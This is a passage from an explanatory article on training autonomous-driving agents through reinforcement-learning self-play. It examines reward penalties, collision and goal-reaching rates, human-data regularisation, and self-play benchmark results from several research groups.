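The reported training times don't quite agree, however. At 15 seconds each, 1,024 scenarios would take more than four hours, but Kazemkhani and colleagues also give the total as about 200 minutes. Elsewhere, they say agents needed 15 hours to reach 95% of their goals on 1,000 scenarios. The 15-hour figure probably comes from the group's older training code, which ran 30 million steps per hour, or 450 million in 15 hours. Running that many steps in 200 minutes would require 37,500 steps per second, in line with the speeds the lab later gave for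 GPUDrive.

Kazemkhani and colleagues say that 95% is far below what human drivers can do and call the agents "extremely aggressive" about reaching their goals. They suggest using the agents to test how other driving software handles unusual traffic. The aggression is unsurprising, since these experiments used the default reward, which has no penalty for collisions and is larger the sooner an agent reaches its goal.

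### 10,000 scenarios in a day

In February 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a much more reliable driver on 10,000 scenarios, using one A100 GPU for a day. The network had only about 50,000 parameters. It controlled only vehicles, and the scenarios had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights.

On 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios, the agents reached 99.81% of their goals. On average, 0.44% of the agents in a scenario collided and 0.31% left the road. Results on the training scenarios were almost the same, with 99.84% of goals reached and 0.38% of agents colliding. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents on 100, 1,000 and 100,000 scenarios, and found no significant performance gap between training and unfamiliar scenarios when the training set had at least 10,000. This supports the lab's 2024 expectation that more scenarios would close the gap.

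The researchers say their agents collide and leave the road at least 15 times less often than two leading models that imitate human drivers. But they describe the imitation models as colliding in 5–6% of scenarios, while their own 0.44% is the average share of agents that collide. If those descriptions are accurate, the two figures measure different things, and the advantage could be much smaller. The imitation models were also built for a different purpose, to reproduce how people drive.

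### When a crash is worth it

In the first version of the study, agents receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lose 0.5 for each collision and 0.5 each time they leave the road. They keep driving after a crash, so they can still earn the reward for reaching the goal.

Whether a crash pays depends on how much the agents discount future rewards, which is again 1% per step. Suppose a car can reach its goal now by clipping another car, or $n$ steps later by waiting. The crash pays if

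$$1 - 0.5 > 0.99^n$$

which is true from $n = 69$. An agent should therefore accept a collision only if it saves about 70 steps, or seven seconds. Scenarios last only nine seconds, so this rarely happens, but Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that colliding may occasionally be the optimal choice.

The time limit gives agents a stronger incentive to collide. An agent that can't reach its goal within 91 steps without a collision gets no reward for waiting, but if it clips a car and arrives two seconds later, it gets $0.99^{20} - 0.5$, or about 0.32. The researchers found more collisions and off-road driving among agents with distant goals, which tried to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes.

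A later version of the paper lists penalties of 0.75 instead of 0.5. With the higher penalties, a crash would have to save 138 steps to be worth it for speed alone, which is more steps than a whole scenario has. An agent about to run out of time could still gain from crashing, though the gain in this example falls to 0.07.

Higher penalties can also teach an agent to stay where it is. At the start of training, an agent that moves at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal, so it may learn not to accelerate. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough random exploration early on for agents to reach some goals by accident.

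### What the averages leave out

The headline results include many agents that start beside their goals and only have to stay there, so Cornelisse and colleagues call their metric over-optimistic. The first version of the paper reports that excluding these agents gives a goal-reaching rate of 99.2% and a collision rate of 1.8%, four times the headline figure. The later version changes these to 99.4% and 0.5%. The lower collision rate fits better with the training curves, which end at about 0.4% and also leave out agents that barely have to move.

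The share of scenarios with at least one failure is much higher, at about 9%, though most of these have just one. If one agent in ten fails in 9% of scenarios and none fail in the rest, the average failure rate is only 0.9%, but someone running thousands of scenarios automatically still has to deal with failures in about one in eleven. Among the scenarios with the most collisions, 15% had roundabouts, which are rare in the data. Large vehicles had trouble with tight corners, and crowded intersections and fast highways also caused crashes.

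A collision rate of 0.5% per nine-second scenario equals one crash every 30 minutes, the rate the researchers give, or one every 20 km at 40 km per hour. They cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agents on goals behind their cars, which the agents had hardly practised reaching. In 13 scenarios with 27 agents, all of which had reached their original goals, the goal-reaching rate fell to 53.5% when the researchers moved the goals. In the full training data, fewer than 2% of agents make a U-turn or drive in reverse, and most of those reversing are pulling out of a parking space.

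After 15 minutes of further training on the 13 altered scenarios, the agents reached all of the new goals. This shows that researchers can quickly fix a known weakness. But the test used the same scenarios as the training, so it's unclear whether the agents learned to turn around in general or only in those 13 places.

### Can these agents drive among people?

In all these tests, the other moving cars ran the same network. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how closely their agents resemble real drivers. The lab studied this question in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, published in June 2026. The lab used PufferDrive to train agents for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

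The method is similar to the lab's 2024 human-regularized PPO but uses about 140 times as many training steps. The imitating network (the anchor) learned from 200 nine-second drives by Waymo's recording cars, 30 minutes in total. The self-play agents received a reward of 1 for reaching their goal and a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training minimised the PPO loss plus 0.075 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the anchor and the agents' network.

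Suppose the anchor would brake at a junction 80% of the time and accelerate 20% of the time. If the agent brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.19, which adds 0.014 to the loss. If it brakes 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.36, which adds 0.10. Small departures from the anchor therefore add little to the loss, but the increase is much larger when the agent rarely does what a person would probably do.

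The anchor drives poorly by itself. In human replay, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for the agent trained with it. The agent learns to drive competently from self-play and its reward, while the anchor makes its driving more humanlike.

The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios. They also picked the 200 in which the test car's recorded path crossed most often with those of other road users:

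| Test | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, human replay | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions, human replay | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Off-road, human replay | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Goal reached with no collision or off-road event, human replay | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| At-fault collisions, 200 hardest scenarios, human replay | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| At-fault collisions, 200 hardest scenarios, rule-based traffic | 3.8% | 2.8% |

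With the anchor, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds compared with self-play alone, but the cars left the road more than twice as often, and the share of fully successful drives barely changed. This still looks like an improvement, because the remaining collisions were also less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 24 km per hour, enough to raise the risk of serious injury substantially, fell from 23% to 2%.

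The anchored agents also took longer to finish a drive, averaging 64 steps compared with 38 for agents trained by self-play alone. They kept more distance, yielded at intersections and avoided cutting in. Agents without the anchor mostly followed a route similar to the human driver's, but drove very fast and got ahead of the human's position.

More human data helped only a little. Three hours reduced the at-fault collision rate to 0.6%, and 30 hours reduced it to 0.8%, a difference within the margin of error. An imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios but scored higher for realism.

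Besides the 30 minutes of human driving, the method used up to 50,000 recordings to supply the maps, starting positions and goals for the self-play scenarios. With only 10 scenarios, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate was 14%, so the method needs many examples of where people start and where they are going, even though it needs few of how they drive. The settings list only one random seed, so the margins of error may not show how much results would vary between training runs.

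### The limits of replayed humans

Because replayed road users don't react, they may run into the test car from behind if it stops where the original car kept moving. The study therefore counts a collision as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. This removes many unfair cases, but some recorded cars cut in so abruptly that a collision was practically unavoidable.

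Replay may also favour the anchored agents. The recorded human got through the same traffic without crashing, so an agent that keeps to a similar route and speed will find gaps where the human did. An agent that arrives three seconds early meets replayed cars that don't slow down for it, as they would have in real life.

The researchers also trained some agents against replayed human drivers, without self-play. These agents had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% when they drove among replayed humans, but 0.8–1.2% when they drove with copies of themselves. Evidently, a network can become good at avoiding recorded cars without becoming equally good at dealing with cars that react.

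The researchers also reran the hardest scenarios with traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, a much smaller improvement than in human replay, and a three-hour anchor lowered them only to 3.6%. Rule-based cars are also imperfect stand-ins for people, but unlike replayed cars, they brake in response to the car ahead. The anchor probably makes agents safer around people, though the two-thirds reduction in human replay may overstate by how much.

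### Self-play outside the lab

Other groups have since trained driving networks without imitating people, and these networks lead public benchmarks. Wu and colleagues trained TerraZero's planner, which has 3.5 million parameters, on 16 A100 GPUs. It scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard test from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. The score combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. On InterPlan, a harder test with construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers, the planner scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system.

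Wu and colleagues used the same network for both tests but adjusted its driving-style settings for each. Its training was not pure self-play, because the traffic included rule-based cars, crashed vehicles and pedestrians crossing mid-block as well as copies of the network. Wu and colleagues attribute the InterPlan result to this variety of difficult scenes.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's self-driving team, casts some doubt on how much self-play contributes to such scores. Its driving network, DriveRL, trained with PPO for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. By default, the network controls only one car per scenario, and the other vehicles follow simple rules or recordings. It still scored 94.25 on the same nuPlan test, about the same as TerraZero.

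Xiaomi's team also tried self-play, letting the network control some of the surrounding cars, and says the benefit on nuPlan "is small". The team attributes this to the benchmark, which doesn't reward more natural interaction because its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. This is plausible, but it also means that a top score on nuPlan is weak evidence for self-play. The team still uses self-play for deployment on real roads because it expects the network to learn from more natural encounters.

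All of these driving networks receive the positions of nearby road users as numbers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), which Vinitsky co-authored, extended self-play to camera-like images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, combines PufferDrive with Madrona's rendering engine and draws each car's view as simple boxes and lane strips. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU.

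Training a large image-processing network with reinforcement learning would still take too much computation, so Rowe and colleagues first trained a small teacher by self-play, using positions instead of images. The image network then drove every car in the simulator and learned to copy the actions the teacher would have taken in the same situations. Because its own driving determined which situations came up, it also learned to recover from its mistakes. Finally, the researchers adapted its image-processing part to real photographs, using matching pairs of real and simulated views.

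They tested the result on HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images reconstructed from real recordings. It scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human drives and 38.1 when that network also had extra simulated data. On average, it completed only about half of each route. In September 2026, *DriveZero* reported 46.6 on the same benchmark, also by training a camera network to copy a teacher, DriveRL, which by default learns without self-play.
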